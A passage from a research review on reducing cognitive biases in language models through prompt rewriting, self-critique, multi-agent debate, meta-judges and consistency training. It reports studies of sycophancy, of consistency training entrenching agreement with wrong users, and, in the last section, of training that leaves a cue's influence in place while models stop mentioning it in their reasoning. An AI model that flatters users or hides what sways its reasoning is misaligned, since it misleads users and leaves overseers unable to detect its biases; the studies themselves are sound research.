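Any cue that the rewriter misses is still in the prompt for the second call. In BiasBuster, GPT-4 removed gender from every group-attribution prompt, but GPT-3.5 reduced the number of prompts that mentioned it by only 8.9%. The framing cue remained in 17.2% of GPT-3.5's rewrites and 2.7% of GPT-4's. It remained in none of Llama 2 13B's, so Echterhoff and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are better at removing cues doesn't hold for every bias.

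The more cues a prompt contains, the more likely a rewriter is to miss one. If it removes each of three cues 90% of the time, independently, it removes all three only 73% of the time. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, self-help deleted the 70% claim but kept the claim about what most people think. It also turned the threat into a request to answer "without fear of punishment". The model then gave the wrong answer. A second pass could catch what the first missed, but the rewriter may well overlook the same sentence again.

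Rewriting can also damage a clean prompt, one with no biasing material to remove. In one finance question, the model had to classify a sentence about trade deficits. Self-help rewrote the question as a request for insight into the effects of trade deficits, which dropped the classification task, and the model answered incorrectly. On clean healthcare questions, self-help lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94% to 69%. The iterative method limited GPT-4o's loss to three points by leaving most clean prompts alone, but GPT-3.5's accuracy still fell from 93.4% to 76.8% under that method.

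Whether rewriting is worthwhile therefore depends on how many prompts contain a bias. For GPT-4o on healthcare questions, self-help gained 47 points on prompts with one cue and lost 25 on clean ones. If a share *p* of the prompts contain such a cue, the gain exceeds the loss when

47*p* > 25(1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be above about 35%. The same calculation gives about 6% for the iterative method. Most ordinary questions probably contain no cue as strong as these, so the loss on clean prompts matters a great deal. Lyu and colleagues reported it in their first version, but a later version covers only prompts with planted biases.

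A rewriter may delete facts that the answer needs. In one BiasBuster example, GPT-4 removed the statement that the professor was already working with Student A. The researchers count this as a status-quo cue because the prompt has no information about how the work went. But a real professor would know, and might have good reason to keep a student who already understands the lab's work. In the gender example, GPT-4 also dropped the fact that the applicant came from Myanmar, which is irrelevant to her maths but could matter for a question about visas or funding. Prompting can also lose useful information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that telling models not to defer to the user also made them take up less information from other sources.

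Finally, when a bias comes from the model's own habits, as primacy bias does, the question contains no biasing text to delete. Yet in BiasBuster, self-help still spread the models' choices more evenly over the four students. In the published example, GPT-4 added an instruction to evaluate each candidate on qualifications and fit, and turned the clipped descriptions into full sentences. Some of the benefit of self-help may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from removing bias. Comparing the self-help rewrites with prompts from which a person had deleted only the cue would show how much.

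## Do critique and debate between models reduce bias?

In critique and debate, a model answers the original prompt, and then the same model or another one looks for mistakes in that answer. Because the prompt is not rewritten, it loses no facts that the answer needs, but the critic usually reads the biasing material too.

Suppose a model has read about the builder's $90,000 loan and recommends lending the bakery $45,000 for its $18,000 oven. Researchers have organised the criticism in three main ways:

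- **Self-revision:** the model reviews its own answer for errors and then answers again in light of the review.
- **Multi-agent debate:** several model instances answer, read each other's answers and arguments, and revise. After a fixed number of rounds, a program counts votes or one designated model gives the verdict.
- **Meta-judge:** several models judge the question without seeing each other's work. Another model, the meta-judge, reads all the judgements and either picks one or writes its own.

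Each design needs a critic whose errors differ from those of the model it criticises. If every model that reads about the builder recommends about $45,000, nobody objects, just as a vote keeps an error that all the samples share. Each also needs a reader who can tell a good objection from a persuasive one. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers are right, the criticism spoils a share *d* of the right answers, and it fixes a share *r* of the wrong ones. Then

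accuracy after criticism = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

which is higher than *a* only if *r*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 90% has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

### A model that revises its own answer

Early models failed to correct their own reasoning when asked to review their answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA). Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again.

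| Model | Questions | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | common sense | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
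| Llama 2 70B | mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Some earlier studies reported gains because a program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. That makes *d* zero, and under this rule GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Without the key, the models could not reliably tell which of their answers were wrong. The request for a review may also have suggested that something was wrong. Llama 2 fell to 43.5% on the mathematics problems after one revision when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

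These four models are long obsolete, and the newest evidence on bias is much more favourable. In the October 2026 tests by Yin and colleagues, self-debiasing improved 20 of 21 results. They argue that correcting a bias is easier than correcting faulty reasoning, because the model already has the ability to judge fairly and only has to use it. On the questions with invented citations, Claude's reviews changed none of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, although that test could not have detected excessive suspicion. Both the models and the task differ from those of 2023, and the results don't show which difference explains the improvement.

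A model that reviews its own verdict might endorse it uncritically. To test for this, Yin and colleagues told Claude in some runs that the verdict came from a different model. This changed the results by at most 0.8 percentage points on any of the seven biases. The test rules out a preference for verdicts labelled as its own, but not errors that the judge and the critic share because they are the same model.

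Yin and colleagues also tried an outside critic, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect four biases. It improved 12 of the 21 results and worsened eight, for an average gain of 0.5 points, compared with 4.6 for self-debiasing. They emphasise that it did badly on biases it wasn't trained to detect, lowering five of nine results. But its largest failure was on position bias, which it was trained to detect, where Gemma's consistency rate fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. A critic whose errors differ from the judge's can therefore do harm if the judge follows its mistakes.

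*Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) tested more combinations of critic and model. Its questions concern social stereotypes, and the study is included here only because it tests self-revision. Each of the 2,118 questions left out the information needed to answer it, so "unknown" was always the correct answer. The critic gave the model's reasoning one point each for being coherent, comprehensive and objective, and the model revised until it scored three points or had made three revisions. The table shows accuracy. "Itself" means the model reviewed its own reasoning in the same conversation. The other critics were separate instances that did not share the conversation.

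| Model that answers | No critic | Itself | Separate GPT-3.5 | Separate GPT-4o mini | Separate Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4% | 52.7% | 58.4% | 86.2% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.9% | 90.1% | 80.6% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 94.1% | 93.6% |

For all three models, a separate copy was a better critic than the model itself. In one question, a Hindu and a Mormon visit a farm, and the model must identify who was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o mini chose the Hindu. In the same conversation, it scored its own reasoning three out of three, while a separate copy scored that reasoning zero because the text didn't identify who it was. By comparison, voting over four chains of thought raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

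Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that a more biased critic can amplify bias. They cite GPT-4o mini's score of 80.6% with GPT-3.5 as critic, compared with 83.3% when it answered without a chain of thought. But the critic was reviewing answers that used a chain of thought, and their accuracy rose slightly, from 77.9% to 80.6%. The bigger problem is that a critic could get a perfect score on these questions by objecting to every definite answer.

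### Debate between a judge and a critic

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how debate affects bias. A judge model scored two answers to the same question and gave its reasons. A critic model, which the researchers encouraged to disagree with the judge, then criticised the judgement and gave its own assessment. The judge could then keep or revise its scores. After three rounds, the judge's verdict was final.

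They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set with human preference labels. They ran each debate twice, changing one feature of the prompt the second time:

- For position bias, they swapped the two answers.
- For verbosity bias, they lengthened the second answer.
- For bandwagon bias, they added a statement that most people preferred one answer.
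- For what they call chain-of-thought bias, they had the models work on the question themselves before judging.

The table shows consistency rates when the same model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, was both judge and critic.

| Bias | MT-Bench, no debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | CALM, no debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
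| Position | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.672 | 0.677 |
| Verbosity | 0.736 | 0.654 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Bandwagon | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.645 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| Chain of thought | 0.795 | 0.723 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.754 |

Ma and colleagues tested nine pairs of judge and critic on four biases and two datasets, for a total of 72 comparisons. The consistency rate fell in all 72 after the first round and was still below its starting level in 70 after the third. The next table shows how the fall in position consistency varied by critic. The last two rows use a critic that the researchers had modified to remove its position bias.

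| Judge | Critic | MT-Bench, no debate | Round 1 | Round 3 | CALM, no debate | Round 1 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Qwen 32B | R1-Qwen 32B | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | GPT-4o mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.723 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.588 |
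| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.793 | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.744 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | 0.814 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.706 | 0.708 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.823 | 0.713 | 0.690 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o mini | Bias-free | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
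| Llama 3.3 70B | Bias-free | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some or all of the fall could be random error. If the critic's objections reversed the judge's verdicts at random, regardless of the order of the answers, then reversing about 8% of verdicts would be enough to lower the rate from 0.772 to 0.696, and reversing 21% would lower it to 0.594, ignoring ties. A critic told to disagree could easily have this effect. The main results don't include a repeat of the debates with an unchanged prompt, which could rule this out.

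The chain-of-thought results are especially hard to interpret as bias, because a judge that changes its verdict after reasoning through the question may have found a mistake. The study does show that this form of debate made judges' verdicts less stable, which is a practical problem even if their preference for a position did not grow.

The bias-free critic used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes the order of its input so that swapping the answers has no effect. With this critic, GPT-4o mini's consistency ended above its starting level on both datasets. Llama's ended slightly higher on MT-Bench and lower on CALM-Alignment. A critic that gives the same verdict in both orders pulls the judge towards that verdict both times, which raises consistency whether or not the verdict is right. PINE removes only position bias, so the result is not evidence about the other three biases.

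Position bias may matter less for other judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judge models and found a position bias of at most 0.04. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

Some older results favour debating judges. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval, whose judge-and-critic structure Ma and colleagues adapted, improved the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10–16% over a single judge. Both findings can hold, because a judge can agree better with people on average while being easier to sway in individual cases.

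### Debate compared with voting

A debate can beat a single answer simply because it produces more answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote over the same number of independent answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three instances that debated for two rounds produced nine answers and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

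*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 small models. Three agents answering over three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions, but they had no advantage over a vote across nine samples. Almost all the benefit of the debate came from the first exchange.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five agents with a vote on their first answers. Averaged over seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4% respectively. Qwen's gap between debate and voting comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73%.

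Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Each agent's urn has one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so its chance of being right is the share *p* of balls in the right colour. After reading *n* answers, it adds one ball for each. If the urn held *S* balls and *c* of the *n* answers were right, the new share is

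*p*′ = (*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*)

If an agent reads answers from agents that are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of *c* is *np*, and the expected value of *p*′ is therefore *p*. For example, an agent with ten balls, six of them right, will on average read three right answers out of five, and (6 + 3)/15 is still 60%. Some debates end with more confidence in the right answer and others with less, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The same model implies that if a cue that triggers a cognitive bias sways 60% of the agents before the debate, it will on average sway 60% of them afterwards.

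The crucial assumption is that every answer adds one ball, however good its argument is. If each right answer added two balls because its argument was more convincing, the example would give (6 + 6)/18, or 67%. If wrong answers were more convincing, it would give 9/17, or 53%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with one by Hu and colleagues, in which agents use each other's answers to infer an underlying concept, and debate can beat a majority vote. Whether debate helps therefore depends on whether good arguments persuade models more than bad ones do. Even people don't judge arguments reliably. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetoric designed to exploit biases moved the verdicts of 369 human adjudicators 8.6 percentage points towards the side using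 it.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much debate could improve. When a program with access to the answer key stopped agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average rose to about 83%. They also tried a method that didn't use the key, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority. It averaged 74% to 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the vote.

Agents seem to give a lot of weight to the majority. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and they abandoned up to 70% of previously correct answers after reading the others' reasoning. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent revise alone and was never more accurate.

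### How a small bias can become a consensus

In the urn model, debate leaves a bias unchanged on average. Debate can amplify a bias if agents respond to a majority more than proportionally, for example if a 60% majority persuades 80% of them. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation from the physics of magnets. For a choice between two options, let *m* be the group's average position, from −1 if everyone chooses one option to +1 if everyone chooses the other. In simplified form, the next round's position is

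*m*′ = tanh(*km* + *b*)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. The term *b* is each agent's lean on its own. The factor *k* is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of other agents each one reads, divided by the models' temperature setting. When *k* is above 1, a small lean reinforces itself.

Suppose each agent alone would choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time, so that *b* = 0.05. With *k* = 0.5, the share of agents choosing it settles at about 55%. With *k* = 2, the share passes 80% in the fourth round and reaches 98% in the seventh. A vote over nine independent answers would choose the favoured option only about 56% of the time.

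Okawa ran two realistic tests over seven rounds. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built a stock portfolio, and the bias was the share invested in US companies. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared answers from those two models, and the bias was a preference for answers from the judges' own model. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two exchanges and performed worse. Performance was measured by return against a world index in the first test and by agreement with human judges in the second. At 0.8 and above, the groups resisted their initial bias better. This matters in practice because evaluators often want repeatable verdicts, which call for low temperatures. Yin and colleagues, for instance, ran their judges at temperature 0.

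In simpler tests, the agents chose between the letters O and I, or assigned tasks to a man or a woman, which tests a social stereotype. These tests had no correct answer, and Okawa could make the agents lean towards one option by a chosen amount. The results broadly matched the equation, except that the estimated conformity of the GPT models on the gender task was negative, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. That is hard to reconcile with the strong consensus among GPT-4.1 Nano agents on the same task.

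The equation also suggests that the bias could be reduced, for example by having each agent read fewer answers or by mixing agents that respond differently. Groups of three identical models ended with average positions between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the lean Okawa gave them. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. In the two realistic tests, mixing agents with slightly different temperatures reduced the bias and improved performance.

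Another remedy is to hide which agent made each argument. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that agents treat an argument differently depending on whether the prompt labels it as their own or another agent's. Removing the labels lowered one measure of this bias from 0.608 to 0.024. Removing them doesn't reduce conformity to the majority, because agents can still count how many agents gave each answer.

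### Meta-judges that read independent judgements

A meta-judge avoids the feedback between rounds, because the models whose judgements it reads are never shown each other's answers. Ma and colleagues tested two versions with the same biases and datasets. In "select" mode the meta-judge picked the best from a pool of judgements, and in "conclude" mode it read them all and wrote its own. The table shows the average change in consistency rate compared with a single judge, in percentage points. The meta-judge figures are for the full pool of four models, averaged over three meta-judges and both datasets. The debate figures are averaged over all nine pairs that had an ordinary critic.

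| Bias | Debate, three rounds | Meta-judge, select | Meta-judge, conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | −9.1 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| Verbosity | −8.2 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Bandwagon | −4.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Chain of thought | −10.4 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

Meta-judges were far more stable than debates, but across all pool sizes they were slightly less consistent overall than a single judge. Their only reliable gain was on position bias with larger pools. For example, GPT-4o mini's position consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 0.793 when it judged alone to 0.854 in conclude mode. Position bias differs between models, so a pool can cancel some of it. The pool did not help against the claim about what most people prefer, which was in every model's prompt, including the meta-judge's. The comparison with debate is uneven because nobody encouraged the meta-judge's pool to disagree.

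Adding the bias-free model to the pool made no clear difference. With GPT-4o mini as meta-judge in conclude mode, position consistency changed from 0.819 to 0.817 on MT-Bench and from 0.854 to 0.863 on CALM-Alignment. In select mode, the meta-judges did not favour the bias-free model's judgements. They had no information showing that it was more reliable on this point, and its judgement was only one of five.

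A more elaborate design gives better results. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, used three models at a time from a set of four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models first solved 220 competition mathematics problems independently. If they disagreed, the method continued in four steps:

1. It keeps one solution for each distinct answer, so that the judges can't see which answer was most common.
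2. A model rewrites every solution in the same plain prose, which removes differences in style.
3. The three models act as judges and choose among the rewritten solutions. If they agree, the method returns that answer.
4. If they disagree, each judge chooses again, but now sees two solutions supporting the strongest rival answer and only one supporting its own choice. The final answer depends mainly on which choices survive.

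The last step uses pressure from the majority to test judges' choices. Judges abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices but only 19.1% of their right ones. If 60% of first choices are right, then about 75% of the choices judges keep are right, compared with 32% of those they abandon. Simply asking again also separated right choices from wrong ones, but less well, with a gap of 32.5 percentage points between the two rates instead of 40.7.

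Rewriting the solutions in one style had a smaller effect, maintaining or improving the judges' accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons. Lee and colleagues report that their method had higher average accuracy than majority voting and other ways of combining the answers. At least one model had found the right answer on 83.6% of the problems, while a majority vote chose it on 72.2%, which left considerable room for improvement. Applying the method to the answers from a debate also raised accuracy.

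This evidence comes from a single preprint, and the method removes biases in how the judges see the candidate answers, not biases in the answers themselves. On a mathematics problem, one of the models has often found the right answer, and the judges can check the working. But if every model recommends too large a loan because it has read about the builder, the judges have only anchored figures to choose from.

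## Can a bias be trained out of a model?

Warnings, rewriting and debate leave the model unchanged, so users have to apply them to every question. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so any benefit carries over to later prompts. How well this works may depend on how the bias got into the model.

### Where biases come from

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. During instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests paired with suitable responses. Biases could enter at either stage, since people with biases wrote much of the material for both. Chance could also affect a model's biases, because fine-tuning uses random starting values and a random order of examples.

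In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate these three influences. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models with published training data. They first fine-tuned each model three times on its original instruction data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. If a bias shrinks after a single fine-tuning run, the change may therefore be due to the seed rather than the debiasing method.

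Next, the researchers swapped the instruction data, a step they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the two pretrained models on each dataset separately, with three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. Similar scores among models that shared a dataset would suggest that instruction data determined the biases, while similar scores among models that shared a pretrained base would suggest that pretraining did.

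Itzhak and colleagues compared the two by treating each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measuring the distances between models. The silhouette score, which summarises how well a grouping fits, is near 0 when models in the same group are no more alike than chance would produce and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
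| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

Grouping by pretrained model fit best and was the only statistically significant grouping on this measure. But 0.104 is low, so models with the same base still differed a lot. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, which could account for some of the effect. That concern is smaller for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of these models that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two datasets.

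A bias that originates in pretraining may not be visible until fine-tuning. One of the researchers' tests measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After instruction tuning, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the two models' instruction-tuning datasets, most T5 models still scored positive and most OLMo models still scored negative, so on this test the pretrained model largely determined the direction of the bias.

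Itzhak and colleagues suggest that it may be better to address biases during pretraining than afterwards. Their results show that a developer can't expect to remove a bias by switching to another general instruction dataset. However, neither dataset was designed to counter biases, so the experiment didn't test whether targeted fine-tuning would work.

### How consistency training works

Consistency training is fine-tuning that targets the effect of a cue directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that later studies build on, known as BCT. It has three steps:

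1. The original model answers a question without any biasing material (the clean prompt), and the researchers save its chain of thought and answer.
2. They add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. This is the biased prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it receives the biased prompt.

In symbols, let *c* be a clean prompt, *b* its biased version, *p* the original model and *q* the model in training. For each question, the researchers sample a response *y* from *p*(· | *c*). Training then minimises

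*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y* | *b*)

where the sum runs over all the questions. The loss is small when the new model gives a high probability to the saved responses despite the cue. For a single question, the average loss over many sampled responses is

average loss = *H*(*p*(· | *c*)) + *D*(*p*(· | *c*) ‖ *q*(· | *b*))

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the original model's clean responses are, and training can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's responses to the biased prompt differ from those clean responses. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

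Neither formula includes the correct answer, so researchers can use the method on questions that nobody has answered. This is its main practical advantage, but without the correct answer, the training can also preserve a wrong one. For example, GPT-4o mini answered that Mahesh, the man who was great at mental arithmetic, was more likely to be a Fields medallist than a police officer. Perfect consistency training on this question would make the model give the same answer even when the user suggested the police officer.

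### One trained bias and eight held-out ones

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 (the June 2023 version) on one kind of biased prompt, in which the user suggests an answer. They paired 10,000 of these prompts with clean responses, half with a chain of thought, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and the researchers varied its position in the prompt. They chose the suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes correct and the model would not simply learn to reject suggestions.

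They then tested the model on new sets of questions with the trained bias and eight biases held out of training. For seven of the nine, the score is the percentage of questions on which the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it, minus the percentage on which it gave that answer without the cue. For the other two, "Are you sure?" and position, the score is how often the model changed its answer. The control model received the same amount of fine-tuning on its own responses to clean prompts. The scores in the table are averages of eight fine-tuning runs per method.

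| Bias | What the prompt contains | Before training | Control | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested answer (trained) | a user's suggestion of a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | a user's doubt about a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Planted answer | a wrong answer that the model appears to have given already | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | the same question with a wrong answer, as an example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
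| Wrong argument | an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares | a symbol that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | a bet whose outcome does not match its expected value | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact | a trivial fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Position | two answers in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Reported average of the eight held-out biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

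BCT reduced the trained bias by 86% and the held-out biases by 37% on average. The control model's held-out average fell by 12%, so some of the improvement came from further fine-tuning of any kind. Compared with the control, BCT reduced the held-out average by 29%. When the training data used only one wording of the suggestion, BCT reduced the held-out biases by 20% instead of 37%.

The improvement was uneven. Chua and colleagues suggest that the wrong argument was hard to resist because it leads the model to copy flawed steps, whereas most other cues only draw attention to an option. Position bias hardly changed, and the control did just as well. The tests did not cover anchoring by an irrelevant number or the framing of gains and losses, so the 37% may not apply to them. The planted answer, the closest test to anchoring, improved by about a quarter.

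Most side effects were small. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, which was no worse than the control's 61.1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy with worked examples in the prompt fell from 74% to 71%. A standard score for following instructions stayed about the same (8.35 before, 8.41 after). Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly. This suggests the model had become somewhat more likely to disregard users even when it should follow them.

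Training the model to resist suggested answers did not make it more consistent in general. When Chua and colleagues asked the same question in ten different wordings, the model's answers varied slightly more after training than before, as did the control's.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires an unbiased version of the prompt, which doesn't exist for some biases. A list of options always has some order, so no prompt is free of position bias. Framing poses a similar problem. If the researchers treated "80% survive" as the unbiased version of "20% die", the model would learn to give the answer that the positive wording encourages for both wordings.

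### Newer models and an activation-based version

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user regardless of whether the user is right. They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, rather than its responses. ACT minimises the squared difference between the activations on the biased prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one, over the text that follows the cue.

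The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, followed by its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion. The questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
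| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The gains are around 10 to 15 percentage points on the Gemma models but only 3.2 on Gemini 2.5 Flash with BCT. Gemini followed wrong suggestions less often to begin with, so there was less to correct. All the Gemini results are with its reasoning turned off.

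This study also shows why the saved responses should come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on clean responses that the older GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often.

Irpan and colleagues stress that consistency methods assume good behaviour on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They fine-tuned models to agree with users about greatest common divisors, then applied consistency training. ACT increased agreement with wrong answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and agreement fell in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by an average of 10.0 points, but agreement fell in 7 of 20 runs, so that increase could be due to chance.

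Africa and Mani attribute this to the fault already being in the models' clean responses. That explanation may be incomplete, because a plain request to calculate a divisor gives the model no opinion to agree with. Either way, a developer could check the responses and leave the bad ones out of training, as Irpan and colleagues did in their safety experiments. But checking responses to reasoning questions would require knowing the right answers, and the method would lose its main advantage.

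### Fewer mentions of the cue

BCT trains a model to reproduce a chain of thought written without the cue, so it discourages any mention of the cue, even an honest one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether this teaches models to hide a cue that still affects them. They used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to resist arguments for wrong answers. On questions where a cue still changed the answer to the one it favoured, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, for the trained bias and, on average, for the held-out biases. This would make the remaining bias harder for a person reading the reasoning to notice.

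Their alternative, rate matching, trains on how often the model follows the cue and leaves the wording of its reasoning free. The model answers the clean and biased prompts many times. If it gives the cued answer at rate *r* on the biased prompt and *r*₀ on the clean one, each response to the biased prompt receives the reward

reward = −(*r* − *r*₀)(*T* − *r*)

where *T* is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response with the cued answer receives −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response receives −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, then pushes the rate down towards 5%. At 5% the rewards become zero.

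BCT did better than rate matching on the trained bias. On the five held-out biases, both methods helped Llama about equally, but only rate matching helped gpt-oss-20b. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to stick with a planted answer. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, except for gpt-oss-20b on the trained bias.

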